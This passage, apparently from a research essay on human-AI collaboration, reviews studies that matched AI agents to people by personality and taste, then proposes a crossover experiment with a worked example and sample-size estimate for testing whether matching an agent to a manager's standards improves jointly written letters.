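When the researchers ran 1,152 of the advertisements on X, an increase of one standard deviation in rated text quality was associated with a 7.0% higher click-through rate. No single pairing of traits had a significant effect on the participants' own view of the teamwork after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

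But Ju and Aral varied personality, and two people with similar personalities can have very different standards for an advertisement. Strangers judged the results, so an agent that perfectly matched its partner's unusual taste might have lowered the score.

### An experiment that would connect the two

None of Li and colleagues' participants worked with an agent, and no published study appears to link TUX or a similar score to the results of later collaboration. Li and colleagues propose extending the research to dialogue and creative work. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) calls for measures that show when a model's strong performance leads to effective collaboration.

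Matching by personality slightly raised TUX, and some personality pairings improved advertisements, but even together these results don't show that pairs with a higher TUX do better work. A simple correlation between TUX and quality would not show it either, because people who are easy to match may also be easy to please.

An experiment could deal with this by giving each agent to one manager whom it matches and another whom it doesn't:

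1. Managers judge a set of letters twice, a few weeks apart. Agents that run on the same language model but have different standards judge the same letters.
2. The researchers subtract the average manager's verdicts and score each pair on what remains.
3. They find two managers, A and B, and two agents, 1 and 2, such that agent 1 matches A much better than B, and agent 2 matches B much better than A.
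4. Both managers write new letters with both agents, in random order, without knowing which agent is the closer match.

Suppose A rates the letters written with agent 1 at 8 out of 10 and those written with agent 2 at 6, while B gives both agents 5. The benefit of matching is

[(8 − 6) − (5 − 5)] / 2 = 1 point.

A's more generous ratings cancel out because the formula compares each manager's ratings only with that manager's other ratings. Agent 1 writes better, by 1 point on average, but this also cancels out because both managers work with it. If the benefit of matching averages a fifth of its standard deviation across such groups of four, the researchers would need about 200 groups, or 400 managers, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

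Researchers should measure several outcomes, since matching an agent to a manager may improve one and harm another. These include the share of first drafts that the manager accepts unchanged and the length of the conversation. The manager could also rate the finished letters a week later, without knowing which agent had helped with each, and people in the position of applicants could rate them too. If matching raised the manager's ratings and lowered the applicants', the agent would have reproduced her blind spots along with her taste.

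Each agent should also judge its own drafts in a new conversation, mixed with letters by others. If an agent that shares the manager's standard rejects many of its own drafts, it failed to apply the standard when writing, so a weak link between its score and the quality of the letters would not mean that the score was wrong. A third kind of agent could predict her verdicts from examples while judging by a different standard of its own. If she did her best work with that agent, knowing her standard would matter more than sharing it.
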